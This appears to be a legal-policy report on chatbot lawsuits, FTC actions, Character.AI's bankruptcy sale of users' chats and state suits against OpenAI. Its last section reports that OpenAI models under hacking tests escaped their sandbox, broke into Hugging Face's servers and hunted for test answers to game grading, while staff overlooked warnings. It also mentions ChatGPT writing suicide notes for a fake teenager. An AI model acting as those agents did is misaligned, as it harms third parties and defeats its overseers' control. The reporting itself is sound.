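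The settlement amounts are confidential, and so is how Google and Character.AI divided them. The division might be more revealing than the amounts, because Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings.

JURIST reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case in January and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the dismissal to October. Both may be right, since courts often close a case when they learn of a settlement and dismiss it permanently once the parties complete the agreement. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether Garcia or the other families received their money before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

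### Meta's settlement with Starbuck

Robert Starbuck, who is now suing Google, reached a settlement with Meta in August 2025. He had sued in April because Meta's chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the US Capitol riot. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, publicly apologised to him soon afterwards, and the company settled before a judge ruled on the claim. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on reducing ideological and political bias in its AI. Neither side has disclosed whether Meta also paid him.

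No court could have given Starbuck that role, since a successful defamation plaintiff mainly wins damages. Meta may have cared as much about its relations with a prominent conservative activist as about the risk of losing at trial. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of how strong his claim was.

Google chose to fight Starbuck's very similar claim. His second 2025 letter to the company came four days after the Meta settlement became public, so Google had reason to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously.

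### Why companies settle

A motion to dismiss is usually the cheapest way for a defendant to end a lawsuit. If it fails, each side must hand over documents and let the other's lawyers question witnesses under oath. Garcia's lawyers could have asked what Google's researchers had warned about LaMDA, an earlier Google model, and what Character.AI's founders knew when they left Google to start the company. Damaging answers could have helped other families too. A trial would also have put a grieving mother in front of a jury, and an appeal could have set a precedent for later cases.

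Settling can make sense even for a company that expects to win. Suppose a company believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning at trial, would owe $50 million if it lost, and would pay its lawyers $3 million either way. Its expected cost of going to trial is $8 million, which is a tenth of the $50 million plus the legal fees. Paying the family $6 million now would save it money, even though it believes it did nothing wrong.

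Families have their own reasons to settle. Garcia still had to prove that the app's design had caused her son's death, and the First Amendment question was still open. A trial would also have exposed his private conversations to far more public scrutiny.

A settlement creates no precedent because no judge decides the disputed facts or law. Conway's 2025 order still stands and other judges can cite it, but they can't treat the settlement as a finding that Character.AI was defective. Federal evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. A very large payment might still suggest to outsiders that a company's lawyers saw a serious risk of losing, but the amounts in the Character.AI cases are secret.

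### What Character.AI changed for minors

After the first lawsuits, Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers, including parental controls. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. It also introduced a system for checking users' ages. Lawyers for the families told Fortune at the time that they worried about how the ban would work in practice and how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on the characters.

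Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company described further measures in 2026. They included directing users who mention suicide or self-harm to support, monitoring conversations more closely, and letting users block other users.

The timing partly supports the claim that litigation caused these changes. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway refused to dismiss the case. But it also came a month after the FTC demanded information from chatbot companies, and in the same month that California enacted a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI faced similar lawsuits and kept ChatGPT open to teenagers, so being sued does not by itself lead a company to ban minors. Character.AI described its measures as "more conservative than our peers".

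The lawsuits, the regulators and the press coverage probably all pushed the company in the same direction. Internal messages might show which mattered most, but Garcia's lawyers will not present any at trial because the case was settled.

The changes do not prove that the earlier app was defective either. US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as proof of an earlier fault, because allowing this might make companies hesitate to fix their products. Plaintiffs can sometimes use the improvement for a narrower purpose, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company denies that it was.

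Because Character.AI adopted the restrictions voluntarily, a new owner could drop them. State attorneys general raised this problem when the company went up for sale.

### Why Character.AI filed for bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure in which a company reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would close the platform if no buyer would keep it running. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* attributes this explanation to the company's chief executive.

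The company gave more specific reasons in court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which Character.AI blamed its cash shortage on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also lists development costs first among the causes and reports debts of more than $50 million.

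The company also had large financial problems. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. It cut this to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, but that was still more than its total revenue, which had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

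According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), Character.AI said in its filings that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that its business was unsustainable even without them. How much it spent on lawyers and settlements is not public.

Unresolved lawsuits over teenagers' deaths may also have made it harder for Character.AI to find the new investors that a company needs when it loses money every month. This is plausible, but the public accounts of the filings do not establish it.

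### The states and the sale of users' chats

The company planned to sell its assets in parts. Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims it held. The licence was non-exclusive, so another buyer could still take over the app.

On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. They warned that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors and noted that users had told the chatbots about their mental health and relationships, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They reserved the right to challenge any sale. Several states had been investigating the company since Garcia sued.

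Jones quotes an exchange from the states' notice in which a chatbot posing as a therapist told two consumer groups testing the app, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Under consumer protection law, this assurance could be deceptive even if the company successfully argued, as the Hangzhou court held, that a chatbot cannot make promises on a company's behalf.

The states also objected to the rules for the auction. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on 4 November. The next day the company filed a standard contract for buyers of the assets Disney did not want. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had proposed. It also excluded investigations and objections by attorneys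 general from its definition of a serious adverse change, which would make it harder for a buyer to back out over them.

Character.AI then chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the platform. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bidder had existed for one day and that its contract named no parent company or investors. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder. Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on 24 November.

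By then 42 attorneys general had objected to the planned sale itself. It covered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Constantin adds that each chat would come with the user's profile and IP address, and that the sale would include risk scores Character.AI had assigned to flagged users. The states argued that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data or follow the existing privacy policy, in which Character.AI said it did not sell personal information for money.

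Bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if a company's privacy policy promised not to transfer it. The judge must weigh the effect on customers, usually with advice from an independent privacy ombudsman. A federal official appointed Lucy Thomson to that role on 18 November. The restriction grew out of the failure of the toy retailer Toysmart in 2000. The FTC objected when Toysmart tried to sell its customer list separately, but was willing to allow a sale of the whole business to a buyer who would keep its privacy promises.

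Character.AI defends the sale on the grounds that the buyer plans to keep the app running. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts and chat histories. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the company is auctioning a collection of secrets, but it does less to address the states' other point, that users need enforceable limits on what the new owner can do.

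The company also announced that it would not transfer accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. It did so less than two weeks after the states objected, so their pressure probably helped. The exclusion will protect only children whose age the company knows, and it does not settle what happens to models trained on children's chats. Jones argues that deleting a conversation does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from it, and wants the court to pause the sale until the court knows how the company built its models.

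The states and Jones point to earlier FTC cases in which companies had to destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with data they had collected from children under 13 through a weight-loss programme. But those companies had agreed to the orders, so their cases are weaker support for forcing the same remedy on an unwilling seller. Destroying the models could also lower the sale price and leave less money for families with claims.

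The chats may be evidence as well as private information. A family still suing Character.AI would need its child's conversations, so immediately deleting every minor's data could protect other children's privacy but damage that family's case. The court could avoid this by having someone preserve the relevant records separately from the business being sold.

### The auction

Character.AI announced the auction results on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the bid at $24.7 million, up from the $10 million in cash that the same bidder first offered. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

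The two bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's reported debts even before bankruptcy costs. The non-cash part may narrow the gap if the buyer takes on some of those debts, as it offered in its opening bid.

As of 6 December, the court had not approved either deal, although some headlines describe the company as sold. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, notes that the court will decide whether the deals go ahead at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete them around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs does not complete its purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

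### What Chapter 11 means for injured people

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Without this pause, the first family to win a judgment could leave little money for everyone else. Families instead submit claims to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. A bankruptcy judge cannot try death or injury claims, so if the company disputes one, it goes to another court unless the two sides settle.

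The pause does not usually cover other defendants, so a family with a claim against Google can continue it unless a judge extends the pause, which may happen in special circumstances. A bankruptcy plan also cannot wipe out claims against companies or people who are not bankrupt themselves without the claimants' consent. In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have done this for the owners of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma.

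The order of payment in bankruptcy disadvantages injured people. Lenders with security over particular assets are paid first, up to the value of those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, are paid next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Most injured people and bereaved families are in the group after that, general unsecured creditors, along with unpaid suppliers. Claims over a death caused by a chatbot get no special priority. Shareholders are paid last.

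A family that settled in January but has not been paid would normally be in this group, although its claim is fixed and it no longer needs to prove it. Even a family that has been paid might have to return the money, because a bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed. Payments from Google or an insurer are generally safer. Liability insurance can also cover unresolved claims, and families can often seek that money without sharing it with the company's suppliers.

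Claimants normally can't sue the buyer of Character.AI's assets over harms that happened before the sale. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. Old claims would then usually attach to the sale proceeds rather than the buyer. The buyer would still be responsible for what it does with the app after the purchase, so a child harmed by the app in 2027 could sue the buyer in the ordinary way.

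The automatic pause does not stop criminal prosecutions, nor does it stop a state from enforcing laws that protect health, safety or consumers. A state that is already suing Character.AI can therefore continue to seek an order against an unlawful practice, and a court can set the penalty the company owes. The state can't collect that penalty outside the bankruptcy, because this would put it ahead of other creditors.

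Congress made these exceptions so that bankruptcy would not free a company to break the law. Courts can still disagree about whether a particular state action protects the public or mainly tries to recover money. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on the same principle when he objected to the sale of the chats, arguing that "bankruptcy should not be used to sidestep these consumer protections".

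### An invented example: too little money for everyone

Suppose a bankrupt chatbot company sells everything it owns for $30 million. It owes $6 million to a bank whose loan is secured by its assets, $5 million for the costs of the bankruptcy, and $1 million in wages and taxes that have priority. After it pays these in full, $18 million is left for general unsecured creditors, who are owed $45 million. Each receives 40 cents for every dollar owed.

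| Creditor | Amount owed | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing supplier | $24 million | $9.6 million |
| First family, with an unpaid settlement | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| Second family, after winning a death claim at trial | $12 million | $4.8 million |
| Twenty injured users, together | $5 million | $2 million |
| **Total** | **$45 million** | **$18 million** |

The supplier receives more than all the injured people and families combined because the company owed it more. Although the second family proved its case to a jury, it loses 60 percent of its award, the same share the first family loses of its settlement.

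If an insurance policy pays the second family $7 million, the family's remaining claim falls to $5 million, and the total owed to unsecured creditors falls to $38 million. The same $18 million then pays about 47 cents on the dollar. The second family receives about $9.4 million, including the insurance payment, and the first family's share rises to about $1.9 million.

If there is no insurance but a solvent company is also liable for the second family's whole loss, the family can seek the missing $7.2 million from that company. This is one reason it mattered so much to Garcia that Conway kept Google in her case.

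## US state and federal action over chatbots

A public authority can often act against a chatbot company simply because the company described its product misleadingly, whereas a family that sues has to prove that the product injured someone. The best-known government cases to have ended by 6 December 2026 were based on misleading descriptions, and they produced little money. Pieces Technologies, which makes medical software, paid Texas nothing in 2024, and DoNotPay, which sold legal help from a chatbot, paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $193,000 in 2025. The states' much larger lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI remain undecided.

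### Completed cases

Pieces sells generative AI that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised that its "critical hallucination rate" and its severe hallucination rate were both below 0.001 percent, or 1 per 100,000. Hallucinations are false statements that a model generates. The Texas attorney general's office investigated and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

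A rate that low is hard to verify. A company that checked summaries at random would have to find no serious errors in about 300,000 of them to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had generated enough summaries for such a check, more than 5.4 million, but someone would have had to compare each summary in the sample with the patient's record.

Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise to a regulator. It agreed to explain more clearly how it describes its tools' performance, and to tell customers how to use the products and what harm they could cause. The agreement included no financial penalty. Pieces denied breaking the law or misstating its error rate, and no court ruled on the dispute. The company also said the attorney general's press release "misrepresents" the agreement.

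DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had not tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. In January 2025, all five commissioners approved a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

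An FTC order against Workado in August 2025 also concerned a testable claim. Workado had advertised its tool as 98 percent accurate at recognising AI-written text, but the FTC cited testing that found 53 percent accuracy on general text. Because the tool classified text rather than generating it, the case offers little guidance on responsibility for a chatbot's answers.

### Why these cases turn on advertising

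Florida's complaint against OpenAI relies on the usual test for deception, which is whether reasonable customers would probably be misled to their disadvantage. The state has to show what the company told the public or left out and how the product actually performed, but it doesn't have to trace a particular person's injury to a particular answer.

Federal law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC could therefore act against DoNotPay because the company had not tested its claims, without finding a customer who had lost a case because of a badly drafted document.

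Adam Raine's parents must connect his conversations with ChatGPT to his death. A state could use the same conversations just to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. It can also use experiments in which nobody was harmed. Florida cites one in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers, and ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl. The experiment could help to show that a promise to keep teenagers safe was false, though it would prove nothing in a wrongful death case.

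This approach is limited because a company can often comply by changing its advertisements without changing the product. A developer that promises little is also harder to sue, although staying silent about a known danger can be deceptive too. Courts tend to dismiss a company's vague praise of its own product as sales talk that nobody takes literally. A statement that safety is at the heart of a company's mission is much harder to prove false than the exact number Texas investigated in the Pieces case.

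### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

Rytr sells a writing tool whose uses included generating customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive people, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews regardless of accuracy. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

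The FTC cancelled the Rytr order a year later, with Ferguson as chairman. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first step under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders that burden AI innovation. Rytr consented, so nobody argued for keeping the order and no court reviewed the decision.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that a supplier is responsible for a customer's deception if it provided deceptive marketing material, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the product to break the law. The agency found that its complaint against Rytr had alleged none of these. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published one. The unfairness claim also failed, because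 the complaint did not adequately describe a substantial injury to consumers.

The lack of evidence of publication was a weakness in the case against Rytr. Ferguson's comparison of Rytr with makers of pencils and typewriters is less convincing, because a pencil does not invent details for the writer, such as those of a holiday the writer never took. In the Hangzhou case over fake product endorsements, the platform that sued could point to its own losses.

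The FTC said it would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving customers about what their AI can do, and named DoNotPay as an example. Ferguson was one of the five commissioners who had approved the order against DoNotPay. A developer therefore still risks federal action when it exaggerates what its product can do, but it has less reason to expect an FTC case merely because someone might misuse that product.

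### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC demanded information from Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. No findings or lawsuits from the inquiry are publicly known. The answers may still be useful to the agency, because they should show what each company knew about its chatbot's risks to children while advertising it.

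### Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, before any state had sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled the public about the app's safety. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over characters that posed as psychiatric experts. Neither case has a publicly reported decision on the merits.

Pennsylvania's case concerns claims to psychiatric expertise that a chatbot produced, whereas people at Pieces and DoNotPay wrote the advertisements disputed in those cases. The state doesn't need a patient who believed the chatbot, an allegation missing from *Garcia*, because its own staff can test the app. The state must still attribute the chatbot's words to the company. Character.AI could answer that users create many of the characters, which would give it a better argument under Section 230 than OpenAI has for ChatGPT's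 own answers. That argument would be weaker if a user had set up a character as a doctor but the model had invented the licence.

The states can continue both cases despite Character.AI's bankruptcy, but an order against the old company may achieve little once someone else runs the app. This is one reason attorneys general have also intervened in the bankruptcy court.

### Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman

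On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the 83-page complaint in Highlands County and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The complaint combines consumer protection claims with those that injured families usually make.

| Claim | Florida's main allegation | Main difficulty for Florida |
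|---|---|---|
| Deception | OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable although it knew that it gave false or dangerous answers | Some of the advertising may be too general to be false |
| Unfair practices | OpenAI offered children a harmful product without proper testing or age checks | The injury must be substantial, hard for users to avoid and greater than the benefits |
| Unconscionable practices | Users had to accept OpenAI's terms or go without | The test concerns one-sided contract terms, but Florida mostly objects to poor safety |
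| Children's data | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | OpenAI must actually have known that it was dealing with children |
| Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable care | Florida must prove causation and a loss for which the state can recover |
| Design defect and failure to warn | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that lacks adequate warnings | The court must accept that ChatGPT is a product |
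| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI falsely said that ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default" | People must have relied on the statement and suffered as a result |
| Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers public health | Courts disagree about applying nuisance law to products that people choose to use |

Florida's deception claim is probably its most promising. The state quotes advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, price products and manage people's healthcare, and alleges that they failed to disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can point to the warnings inside ChatGPT, which helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. But the Georgia court in that case was considering one journalist who had seen the warnings repeatedly. In an advertising case, a court would consider what the whole message conveyed to ordinary customers, some of whom saw the advertisement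 before seeing any warning.

The other consumer protection claims are less certain. Under Florida's statute, courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretation of the similar federal law, so OpenAI can use the Rytr decision against the unfairness claim. Florida has a good answer because it describes deaths and other specific injuries, while the FTC's complaint against Rytr described no injured consumer. On children's data, Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, but it infers OpenAI's knowledge largely from news reports and research. Even if OpenAI knew that many children use ChatGPT, that is different from knowing that a particular user is a child.

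Many of the violent incidents in Florida's complaint happened outside the state, including the killings in Connecticut and British Columbia. Their location matters little to the deception claims, because Floridians saw the same advertising regardless, but it matters more to the negligence and product liability claims, for which Florida seeks damages. Florida asserts that its attorney general may bring such claims whenever the public interest requires, but a court may ask what the state itself lost when a chatbot injured one of its residents.

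A public nuisance claim would avoid some of these problems because it concerns harm to the community as a whole. Several states brought such claims against opioid makers, with mixed results. Oklahoma's highest court rejected one in 2021, reasoning that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product, but that ruling doesn't bind Florida's courts.

#### What Florida wants

Florida is asking the court to permanently bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. It also wants OpenAI to notify parents of children under 13, obtain their verified consent and let them see the information it has collected. The state is seeking civil penalties, damages and its legal costs.

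Florida went further in late September, when Attorney General Uthmeier asked for an order to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a request for a temporary injunction. No ruling has been publicly reported.

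A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the party asking for it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and if the injunction would serve the public interest. An order to keep children off ChatGPT in Florida would at least follow from the allegations about children. The restriction on new models is much harder to justify, because a company can stop misleading Floridians by changing what it tells them, and OpenAI develops its models in California for users everywhere. The judge would also have to decide which guardrails were good enough and who should approve them.

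#### The case against Altman personally

Nine of the ten counts, all except fraudulent misrepresentation, name Altman. A chief executive is not automatically liable for a company's conduct, but Florida courts have held officers personally liable under the state's consumer protection law when they took a direct part in the unlawful conduct. The state therefore needs evidence of Altman's own decisions and statements.

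Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Its most serious allegation is that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to the day before a Google release and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. If emails or testimony support this, it could be strong evidence of negligence. For now, the allegation rests on press reports and the accounts of former employees.

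The deception claim may be easier to connect to Altman. Florida quotes him promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and because he said this publicly, the state doesn't need a leaked document to prove it. OpenAI could call the phrase an obvious exaggeration, but Florida would reply that people ask ChatGPT about medicine and tax because they believe claims like this.

A long part of the complaint covers matters that have little to do with Floridians, including Altman's earlier companies, a dispute at the investment firm Y Combinator and the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss him in 2023. Courts usually don't let a party prove misconduct by showing that someone behaved badly on other occasions, though the board's complaints about safety reviews could be relevant to what Altman knew. Florida also quotes his 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the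 world". A warning about human extinction is poor evidence that he knew a chatbot might encourage a teenager to harm himself, and because he made it in public, it hardly shows that he was hiding the danger.

Altman lives in California, so he may also argue that a Florida court has no power over him, as Character.AI's founders did in *Garcia*.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first tried to keep the suit away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida had prepared for this by stating that it was making no federal claim, although its count on children's data relies on the standards of a federal privacy law. In September a federal judge in Fort Pierce returned the case to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not assess Florida's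 allegations.

Florida emphasizes the shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT about media coverage of shootings, busy times at the student union and how a handgun works. It also describes Raine's death in detail. OpenAI has denied responsibility for both in other cases, but its defenses there work better against the negligence claims than against the deception claim, because OpenAI could have misled parents about ChatGPT's safety even if ChatGPT caused no deaths.

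### How the penalties could add up

Florida's consumer protection law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida does not have to prove that anyone intended to harm users.

The total depends mainly on what counts as one violation, and Florida's complaint does not propose a way to count them. It alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. The table below uses the lowest round numbers that fit those allegations, but its figure for advertisements is invented.

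| What the court counts | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each Florida user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each Florida user | 2 million | $20 billion |

By comparison, the whole sum DoNotPay paid would cover 19 violations at Florida's maximum rate.

A jury may decide whether the company broke the law, but judges usually count the violations and set the penalty. They can go far below the maximum, taking into account how serious the conduct was and what the company can afford. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

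In a California case over surgical mesh, the trial judge counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications, such as brochures, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million of the total but struck out the penalties for sales conversations, because the state had not proved what the company's representatives said in them. OpenAI could make a similar objection if Florida tried to count every user without showing which advertisements they had seen.

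Civil penalties normally go to the state. To be compensated, a bereaved family would still need its own lawsuit or a settlement in which the state set aside money for victims.

### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Montana adds a claim under its privacy law. Iowa has a separate count about autonomous agents. California sued OpenAI separately in November.

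Bernard and Hendrix think the case against OpenAI resembles the states' earlier cases against Meta, which agreed in August to a large settlement over teenagers' use of social media. The states allege that OpenAI, too, designed its product to create dependence, by making the chatbot flatter users and imitate human emotion. They also say the company's nonprofit origins, its age ratings and an unfulfilled promise to devote computing power to safety research gave a false impression of safety.

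A statement usually counts as deceptive only if it could matter to the customer's choice, so some of these statements support a deception claim better than others. Parents see an app's age rating when they decide whether to let a child install it, so a rating of 12+ or 13+ could easily affect that decision. The computing promise is more precise. Florida, which makes the same accusation, alleges that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of its computing power and gave it 1 to 2 percent. But few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker allocates computing power.

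OpenAI faces lawsuits from ten states, including Florida and California, over its safety claims. One California judge manages the families' cases in San Francisco, but no state judge can take over lawsuits filed in other states. Each court will apply its own state's law, and a ruling in Arkansas will not bind a judge in Arizona, so OpenAI could win in several states and still owe penalties in another. It may therefore prefer to settle with all the states at once, as Meta did, in which case no court would decide what its safety claims mean.

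### Florida's criminal inquiry

Uthmeier began investigating OpenAI before he sued and later expanded the inquiry to possible criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 29 September 2026). No charges have been reported since the article appeared.

Prosecutors would face a higher standard of proof than in the civil case. In Florida, a person who helps someone else commit a crime is also generally guilty only if they meant the crime to happen. A company acts through its people, but the gunman was talking to a chatbot, so it is difficult to see who at OpenAI had the necessary intent unless an employee read the conversations and wanted the attack to succeed. A charge based on extreme carelessness would not require that intent, but prosecutors would still have to connect the carelessness to the deaths.

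In September Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests he considers the present law inadequate. Even if Florida adopts it, the state could not use it to punish OpenAI for the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

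### Federal attempts to limit state action

The Trump administration has tried to restrain state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025 the White House issued an executive order on what the law firm blog Alston Privacy calls federal preemption of state AI laws. Preemption means federal law overrides conflicting state law. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome.

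An executive order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. This order has little direct effect on most of the claims against OpenAI and Character.AI, because the states rely mainly on general laws against deception, negligence and nuisance that are much older than chatbots.

The companies would also struggle to argue that punishing false advertising puts a state in conflict with federal policy, since the FTC promised in its Rytr decision to keep doing the same. Florida's request for control over new models is more vulnerable. If a judge in one state could decide how OpenAI develops models for the whole country, the company would have a much better argument that the state was interfering with a national policy and with commerce outside its borders.

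## Lawsuits over OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. A nonprofit law group sued over the break-in in September, and Iowa added a claim about agent testing in October. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in, which most of the other states treat as a side issue. By 6 December, no court was publicly known to have decided whether a developer is liable for what its agents do unasked.

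### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products and ran in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet anyway and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. Many of its agents were still attacking days after finding a correct answer, because they expected the grading software to check how they had found it, which it did not.

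Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data to a public page. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

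The lawsuits depend more on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand than on the number of agents. In late May, one team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity, and on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, and says the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the messages were. This may be a weak defence in a civil case, because courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

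OpenAI and California give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team. In its August account, it dated the alert to 19 July and said it found the link to Hugging Face the next day. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it, so even by OpenAI's dates, Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

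### From a warning letter to lawsuits

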